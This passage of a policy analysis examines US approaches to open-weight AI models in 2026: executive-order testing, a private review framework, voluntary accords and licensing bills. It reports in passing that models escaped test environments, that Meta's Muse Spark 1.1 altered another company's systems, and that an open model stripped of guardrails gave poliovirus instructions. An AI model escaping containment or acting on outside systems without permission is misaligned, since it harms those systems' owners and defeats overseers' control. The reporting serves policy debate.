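5. Ask how easily defenders can respond to the new risk. Software suppliers can use Heron too. If they find and fix enough flaws to block a quarter of the break-ins, the extortionists get into 90 clinics and extort 45, fewer than before the release. If the fixes block only one break-in in twenty, they extort 57.
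6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate assumes that real clinics resemble the test network, that the extortionists do not retrain Heron, and that they still attack only 200 clinics.

The assumption about the number of clinics attacked matters most. If Heron works unattended while the Chinese model needs constant help, the extortionists might attack 2,000 clinics. With the same success rate and backups, they could extort 600, and Heron would add 550 victims instead of ten.

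When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But they found considerable marginal risk and weak defences for fake intimate images. They also found that the research then available was too thin to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. Models have improved greatly since, so the cyber assessment is out of date, even if the method still holds.

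The method also does not settle who has the burden of proof when evidence is missing. The signatories of the July letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would let a developer publish unless someone could show the danger. Supporters of a ceiling can accept all six steps and still want the developer to show that the model adds little danger. They have a strong reason, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. Opponents reply that delay also does lasting harm if foreign companies win customers who then never switch. That may be true of a general restriction, but it is less convincing for a short delay to a single model.

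Some opponents also object that publishing weights is protected speech, but that concerns the government's legal powers and not the danger of a release.

### Support in Washington

Officials have supported this position mostly by promoting American open models, as Cairncross did in Las Vegas. The administration's August testing framework also leaves those models out. Neither the promotion nor the omission is a finding that a ceiling would be harmful.

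The main bill of this kind in Congress is H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists it for a subcommittee session. The subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full committee, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

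Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify whatever discourages people from using American open models and develop policies to help American companies compete. It would also study whether models from foreign adversaries put personal data or supply chains at risk, censor content, have weak safeguards against misuse, or could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The department would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

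Evans' office does not describe a limit on American releases, and its summary does not list safety among the points of comparison. If a Chinese open model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, the department would have to assess that danger, while an American model with the same ability would appear in the comparison as an equally capable product.

The committees that oversee homeland security and competition with China have made the economic argument in more detail. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security said the two committees were examining whether American companies and cyber defenders had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the committees' report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

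The report's main usage figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) explains that in August 2026 open-weight models received 60 per cent of the token requests OpenRouter handled from the United States, and that most of those models were Chinese. The committees cautioned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since companies can run them privately. The figure could also overstate their use, because people who use OpenRouter are shopping around, and a company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in its records.

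Price is a large part of the attraction of Chinese models. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, although the committees did not estimate the cost of running a model privately. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Anysphere said it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

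The report makes 12 recommendations. The committees would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They would also launch a "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power, shared facilities for testing models, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren thought the initiative was an excellent idea but found the report vague about the security risks of Chinese models. He thought the bigger danger was that American companies would fail to compete.

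These findings make a good case for more American open models and a much weaker one against a high ceiling. Airbnb's customer-support system would work just as well with a model that could not plan a cyberattack. Anysphere is a harder case because it sells a coding tool and wants the model that is best at programming, which may also be the best at hacking. The proposed initiative would make such cases more common. If American open developers could train on the country's strongest closed models, their models would improve faster, including in the abilities that worry supporters of a ceiling.

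### Which ceiling they might accept

The July signatories favour protections based on demonstrated harm, but they do not say what would demonstrate harm or at what capability level a limit would stop being "premature". If they mean harm that has already happened, the standard would not protect against a pandemic, because the weights would be widely copied before the harm was known. If controlled tests can also demonstrate harm, the letter is compatible with a capability threshold, provided the tests measure what a release would add.

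Their views on the level probably differ. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", as The Indian Express reported, so he would presumably oppose a ceiling that kept open models well behind closed ones. Meta said in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 that it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack unless it could first reduce the risk. This is in effect a capability ceiling, but Meta wrote it, would run the tests itself and could change it at any time.

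## The case for voluntary tests, with open models exempt for now

The Trump administration promotes American open models, but since June 2026 it has also asked to test the strongest AI models before release. Officials want the tests to be voluntary and to cover only closed models until open models are as capable as the best closed ones. The policy consists of Executive Order 14409 and a testing framework that the White House has kept private.

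### What the June order asks of developers

President Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, although some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. David Sacks, who had left his job as AI adviser in March to co-chair a White House technology council, talked him out of signing in a last-minute call, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles persuaded Trump to sign a shorter version on 2 June.

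The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the agency that protects civilian networks) 60 days to create, among other things, a classified process for testing models for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the order does not define the term any other way. The testing section does not mention computing power, biology or loss of control, and it does not distinguish open weights from closed ones.

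The other was a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and the public gets the model later still, though press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. That sequence suits a hosted model, whose developer can let in a few customers at a time. An open-weight model usually skips the partner stage, since everyone can download it on the first day. Its developer could add that stage by first sharing the weights privately with a few security teams.

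The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Uploading weights is a form of publication, so officials could not use this section to make a company keep them private.

### The framework that companies saw in August

Officials finished the framework in time for a meeting with companies on 4 August, one official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House had still not published the text on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Outsiders know about it from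 people, nearly all unnamed, who attended the briefings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the fullest account, a model qualifies for review only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to send versions close to launch.

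In The Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar reported that "state-of-the-art" refers to performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. His sources expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. They also expected the White House and the companies to disagree about which models qualified.

The wording may also have made the threshold relative to other models. Under the order, the NSA could set a fixed score, and every model that reached it would count. "State-of-the-art" normally means close to the best available, so a model can lose that status when better ones are released, without becoming less dangerous.

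### Which open models were exempt

If a covered model must be closed-source, as Axios reported, the framework exempts every open model, whichever country it comes from. The first reports seemed to disagree because each described only part of this exemption. Ramkumar wrote that the framework exempted American companies' open models. Bloomberg reported, in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, that officials had told American companies it would not apply to their Chinese rivals' open-weight models.

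In practice, the exemption mainly affects American developers, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer for the tests. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration was considering separate measures against Chinese models.

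Axios also reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models that have already been released. Officials could keep this clause even if they later ended the exemption, because it would not prevent them from testing an open model before its release.

Not all American open developers welcomed the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found some who argued that customers might prefer closed models because these would look "government-approved". Others thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials had largely left open-source developers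 out of the preview.

### The plan to include open models later

The exemption was provisional from the start. At the 4 August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the tests to open models, Mitchell reported in The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026). On 12 August WIRED reported that an extension was almost certain. According to a Chinese-language summary of the WIRED article, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a White House official expected the change within months. Open models would be tested before release once they had the same "frontier" capability as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

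According to the same article, officials wanted the change because businesses may hesitate to use cheaper open models if only closed ones can earn official approval, and American companies may then have less reason to build open ones. Some officials admitted privately that up to 30 days of testing could also hold the technology back. So their reported worry about a double standard was more about the market for open models than about any danger from publishing them. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) described the planned extension as part of the voluntary scheme, so open developers could still decline.

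As of early December, the White House did not appear to have announced the extension, and there were no known reports that it had reviewed an open model. An unannounced change to a private document would be hard for outsiders to detect.

The reported plan also leaves unclear whether the line would move as closed models improve. Suppose GPT-5.6 breaks into the simulated company network in eight attempts out of ten, and Heron, which succeeds in six, is exempt. A year later, Heron's successor succeeds in eight. If the line is still GPT-5.6, the successor qualifies for testing. If "frontier" means the best closed models at the time, and they now succeed every time, the successor is exempt, and so is every later open model that stays a little behind. WIRED's source named particular models, which suggests a fixed line, but the "state-of-the-art" condition in the August framework suggests a moving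 one.

There are good reasons to test open models at a lower level of capability than closed ones. Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 only for selected American organisations, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). If open and closed models shared the same threshold, an open model slightly weaker than Mythos could avoid the tests and still give everyone hacking skills that few people had before. Its users could also remove any safeguards it came with.

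The case for waiting is that open models were not yet capable enough to need testing. In June, R&D World (2026) reported that the cheap open-weight models fell below the order's threshold. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, said that small models could not yet find security flaws independently, and that the order would obviously cover them if that changed. While open models are well behind, testing closed ones first also gives the government early warning of what open models may later be able to do, as NTIA's scheme was meant to. But by July, Kimi K3 had beaten leading American models on some benchmarks. If the exemption depends on a large gap, someone has to keep measuring it, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are doing so.

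### Why officials want it flexible, private and voluntary

Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the main reason for a flexible scheme at a security conference in August, saying that formal regulation would "strangle growth" and would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process, The Straits Times reported. The pace of releases gives him some support. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier models at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review would take up most of those 49 days. WIRED reported that officials had hoped to settle the guidelines in a single administrative action but had to keep revising them because models improved so quickly.

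This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring tests at all, because Congress could require testing and let an agency update the benchmarks as often as it liked.

One argument for keeping the scheme voluntary is that formal regulation would only help China overtake the United States, which an official told WIRED is the president's view. A voluntary scheme also spares the government having to justify each request in court. It depends on companies being willing to cooperate, and the largest generally have been. According to Coleman, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request before releasing it publicly on 9 July. Forlini reported that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of its release later that month.

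The companies may have felt they had little choice. Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), concluded that participation might become nearly mandatory in practice. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June had already shown that the government could act against a model it was worried about.

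In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British government testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico article summarised in Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request cast further doubt on whether testing is voluntary. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a longer account in Greek, quotes a senior official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic seems to have complied in the case of Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations, but British testers did get OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

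Mitchell reported that defenders of secrecy cite national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. Secrecy makes some sense for the benchmark. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and adversaries could learn what worries the agency. Secrecy makes much less sense for the programme's rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

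### What the scheme leaves out

Supporters of both stricter and looser AI regulation object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook only companies can read "doesn't work". Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the document, and in September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it.

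The hidden threshold is a particular problem for companies that release open weights, because they usually decide early whether a model will be open and build their business plans around that choice. A company that doesn't know the threshold may spend heavily on training a model, then find that officials want access to it for a month or have doubts about releasing it at all. Under the order, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, which would help once open models are eligible. Outside researchers have no similar way to check whether the threshold is sensible.

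The order's trigger also covers only hacking, one of the three dangers. A model that made it much easier to produce a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, whether it was open or closed. The August framework's phrase "national security risks" could include biology, but the reported benchmarks concern hacking. OpenAI restricted its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind over biosecurity concerns in April, R&D World reported, and that was the company's own decision.

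Hacking tests cover autonomy a little better, because a model needs some hacking skill to break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July. But these tests don't show whether a model will use that skill without permission. Two models with the same score could differ in whether they stay within their instructions.

The order also sets no failing score, no consequence for a bad result, and no rule for what happens on the 31st day. Before officials presented the framework, the Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Leaving out open models is an example of such a narrow definition.

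Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, thought the exemption reflected a deeper problem. He wrote that the United States has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models, and that a voluntary scheme that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies (Citizen Digital's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*).

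Still, a test with no consequence for failing can reduce harm if defenders use the time before release well. R&D World reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser with help from Mythos while Anthropic was restricting the model to vetted partners. A similar head start would be more useful before an open release, because the developer cannot block attackers from using the model afterwards. This is the best argument for ending the exemption for open models, even if the scheme stays voluntary.

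### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was even lighter. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord is only 308 words long, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and outside auditors will check it independently. A committee of independent directors will read the audits and make the company fix any problems. The agreement has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally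 binding".

The law firm's list contains no commitment on open weights, which Meta and Nvidia both publish. Some of the controls could apply before publication. For example, an auditor could warn Nvidia's directors about a model the company planned to publish, and the directors could hold it back. But the four layers include no level of danger at which the directors would have to do so. Monitoring during deployment would not cover private copies. The Accord does at least cover biology, unlike the June order's trigger.

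Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies promised to hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The quoted passages do not mention open weights either.

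### What would turn the scheme into a ceiling

Ending the exemption would not be enough to create a ceiling, because a developer could still refuse to submit its model, or publish the weights despite a bad result. The government would also have to define a failing result and require developers of strong open models to submit them and keep the weights private until officials had decided. The June order does not authorise any such requirement, so the authority would have to come from elsewhere. Bessent proposed a more formal system, an industry-funded regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, but Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk persuaded Trump to stall it, according to the Hindustan Times.

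The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a voluntary condition on release. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. Congress would grant this protection to labs that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal would probably lead to more open releases, and it would not be a general ceiling, because labs that did not want the protection could skip the evaluation.

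The scheme could also become an informal ceiling. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so if officials asked an open developer to keep a model from foreigners until they had reviewed it, as they did with the British testers, the developer would have to delay publication. A company that did not dare to refuse would then have to meet a secret pass mark before release, with no obvious way to appeal.

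## The case for federal approval before release

Some members of Congress want to replace such informal pressure with a law. Under their proposals, federal officials would examine the most capable models, open or closed, before release. The strictest proposals would bar release until an agency approved the model. None has become law. The best-known bill, from 2025, would require developers to take part in government tests but would let them publish a model that did badly.

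### The first licensing plans

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a licensing framework in September 2023. An independent federal body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test their models before deployment and report incidents afterwards.

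In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a plan limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Under the plan, a developer's licence would determine how widely it could share a model. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. A company could therefore be allowed to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights, which would in effect be a capability ceiling on open weights.

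The senators turned the plan into a bill, S. 5616, in the last weeks of that Congress. In its opening clauses, they combined action on "extreme risks" with the goal of keeping the American industry ahead of foreign adversaries, and warned against requirements that would bar new entrants. Congress ended its session without passing the bill.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

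Under the bill, to "deploy" a system means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it outside the developer's custody, and the definition specifically includes open-source releases. The bill does not define "open-source", so a company that withheld its training data might argue that its model was not open-source. The argument would probably fail, because uploading the weights puts the model outside the developer's custody anyway.

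Developers would have to participate in the programme and hand over whatever the department needed for it, which could include the code, the training data and the weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The department would use the tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary and threats to critical infrastructure, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". If a later law required models to pass these tests, a model could fail because it threatened too many jobs.

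### One open model under the 2025 bill

Heron would be exempt, since its training took only 3 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its developer builds a larger model, Heron 2, with a trillion weights, and trains it on 33 trillion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training would take about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. The company would become a covered developer before training begins, because the definition includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run".

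Training ends on 1 March, and the company plans to publish the weights on 1 April. The company gives the Energy Department the weights, code and training data it requests. The department's testers then try to make Heron 2 misbehave, using jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Heron 2 breaks into a simulated company network eight times out of ten.

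The bill does not require the testers to retrain the model first, as an attacker with the weights could, though the department could choose to do so. If it tested Heron 2 only as the company delivered it, the results might be accurate for a hosted product but understate the danger of releasing the weights.

On 25 March the department sends the company a formal report on the risks it found, with recommended safeguards. The company reads the report and uploads the weights on 1 April anyway. It has complied with the bill, because it participated and supplied everything the department requested. The bill sets no score that Heron 2 had to reach and gives the department no power to stop the release.

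The bill contains no "required safety criteria", although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a system could not enter commerce until it met them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* correctly says the bill bans deployment unless the developer is complying, though it also refers to "pre-market approvals".

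The company could still have trouble if the tests ran late, because the bill sets no deadline for them and does not define when a developer has finished participating. If the department decided that participation lasted until its report was ready, it could hold Heron 2 back for months without finding it dangerous. The bill may therefore be harder on a model with slow tests than on one that fails them quickly.

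If the company had skipped the programme and published on 1 March, it would have owed at least $31 million by 1 April. It could presumably stop the daily fine by joining late, but by then thousands of people might have copies.

The bill could also cover companies that modify a model after its release. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, but does not explain what "substantially" means. If a startup with six employees downloaded Heron 2, retrained it on legal documents and posted its version, it might have to submit that model to the Energy Department or face the same minimum fine as Meta. Companies that adapt open models would have good reason to want a narrower definition.

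### Why supporters accepted a bill with no pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including standards and licensing requirements based on the test results. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

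The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praised the bill for taking that prospect seriously and for pushing Congress towards permanent rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicted much the same outcome but objected to it, calling the reporting duty and its fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation.

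In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. But a 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a title on AI risk with section headings nearly identical to the bill's, including the "obligation to participate".

### The Senate Democrats' bills

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) instead uses a capability threshold. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the tests for what counts as high performance. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 5061 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce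 Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*.

The words "could be modified" suit open weights better than the 2025 bill's count of operations. They would cover a model that, as published, refuses to help with an attack but helps after a day of retraining. They could also cover too much, since almost any large model could become dangerous with enough further training. The Board would have to decide how much modification to assume.

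A provider would have to give the NSA its model, including the weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. The bill does not define introduction into commerce or mention open weights, but the section's title refers to "public release", which would naturally include uploading weights. The NSA would then send the provider security guidance, but the provider could ignore it, and a bad result would not block the model's release.

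Warner's penalties would work poorly for open weights. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by that person" remained available, but a publisher could argue that it no longer controlled copies on other people's machines. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the provider seven days to correct the violation by handing the model to the NSA and withdrawing it from commerce. A hosting company could withdraw its model quickly, but a company that had published the weights could take down its own page and still not know whether it had complied.

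A later bill from Senate Democrats would have created an AI Safety Board and given the government 45 days of access to a model before release, more than twice as long as the NSA would get under Warner's July bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the AI Safety Board bill in September 2026.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to control development as well as release. On 3 September 2026 they announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders proposed in March, would stop construction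 until Congress protected the public from AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes two kinds of prohibited system. One can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The other matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so. This second definition is much easier to meet than the 2025 bill's definition of superintelligence, which requires human-level ability in "most domains or tasks" along with long-term autonomy and a potential to escape control. Depending on how officials interpret "a broad range", the ban might cover models that companies already sell.

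Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would require companies to get authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models that are not superintelligent, and approval before deploying them. A new cabinet-level department would inspect the models and could order a company to change a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable.

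The sponsors' summary does not define "deploy" or mention open weights, but uploading a model for anyone to download is clearly distribution. The ban on superintelligence would also cover acquisition, so people who downloaded a prohibited model could break the law along with its publisher.

Individuals who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose assets connected with the violation and their authorisation to operate, the latter of which the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The bill remains in committee. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, but noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had both campaigned against data centres.

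### Charters, and a bill that is not really an approval bill

Representative Jayapal's charter plan would require licenses for AI companies as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast reports that an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, while smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities.

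Her plan would especially disrupt American open models because of who makes them. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and a chartered company could not operate a social network. Nvidia, which sells chips and publishes models, and Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, would apparently have to split up or stop making models, however safe their models were. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a university group that published a model would need a charter.

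Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties, but no requirement for federal approval. The bill's power to stop a model would apply only in an emergency. That puts it closer to Anthropic's draft than to a licensing law, although Maloy, a Utah Republican, said that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which could suggest mandatory approval before release. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text.

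| | Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Warner, July 2026 | Sanders–Casar, September 2026 | Jayapal framework, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a covered system | Providers of frontier models | Anyone, for the ban; developers and distributors of advanced models, for approval | AI companies, a term the framework does not define |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Dangerous capability, including after modification | Human-level or humanity-threatening ability for the ban; technical criteria for approval | "High-risk" systems |
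| Testing body | Energy Department | NSA, with tests developed by a new board | New cabinet-level department | New charter authority |
| If the model does badly | Report and recommendations; the developer may still release it | Voluntary guidance | No approval; the department may order changes or disable it | No approval |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation and assets | Perjury for false safety certifications |
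| Does publishing weights count? | Yes, explicitly | Almost certainly | Yes, as distribution | Probably, as release |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | In committee | In committee | Not introduced |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill and Jayapal's framework would require federal approval before release. All of the bills will lapse in early January unless members reintroduce them in the new Congress.

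### Why supporters want the check before publication

Timing matters to supporters because an order to disconnect or change a model would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. Refusing approval is therefore the only power the Sanders–Casar bill would give the new department that would work reliably on an open model.

In an August 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, cited a security test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems. The model had got onto the internet because the testing firm misconfigured the environment. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, 27 days after putting the model on sale. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argued that this was, if anything, a reason to test that version more strictly. Meta could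 still correct or withdraw version 1.1 after 27 days, which it could not have done with published weights.

MacCarthy wants Congress to require risk reviews of both open and closed models and to ban any model that fails. Critics say that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since everyone else could find a copy. He compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The government can give orders to all of these companies. Ordinary businesses would avoid a banned model that circulated underground, just as they avoid stolen credit cards.

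MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary businesses, but they are not the main danger. A criminal group that already had the file could run it on its own hardware. A ban after publication can therefore limit how many people use a dangerous model, but a ban before publication can also keep it from the most determined users, provided that nobody steals the weights. MacCarthy's enforcement argument best supports a review before release, with action against hosting sites as a fallback.

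He is less convincing on safeguards. He reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus, and that the model answered. He replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on the closed models' answers. But the company hosting a closed model can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job. An agency that approved open weights because the model refused dangerous requests would be relying on a safeguard that users could remove.

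Supporters also acknowledge that testing before release has limits. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford told lawmakers that it is "important, but it is not enough", and urged them to also require reports of harm after release. Developers can use such reports to repair a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the reports come too late and mainly help with decisions about the next one.

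### How long a developer would wait

Opponents worry first about delay. R&D World put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier models at 49 days, and a 45-day review would take up nearly all of it. Companies that use open models would also have to wait, and could download a Chinese model in the meantime.

A developer could shorten the wait by submitting an early version while training continued. The delay would also do less harm than the 49-day figure suggests, because businesses often keep using an open model long after its developer has produced a successor. A hospital that plans to run a model for two years loses little by getting it six weeks later, though a startup that wanted to sell the hospital a product based on that model might lose the contract.

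The harder problem is what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked agency will let dangerous models through, and if it counts as refusal, the agency will block safe models without giving a reason. The 2025 bill avoids the choice by having no deadline. The Sanders–Casar bill clearly favors waiting, since it would stop advanced development until the new department had been set up and had written its rules.

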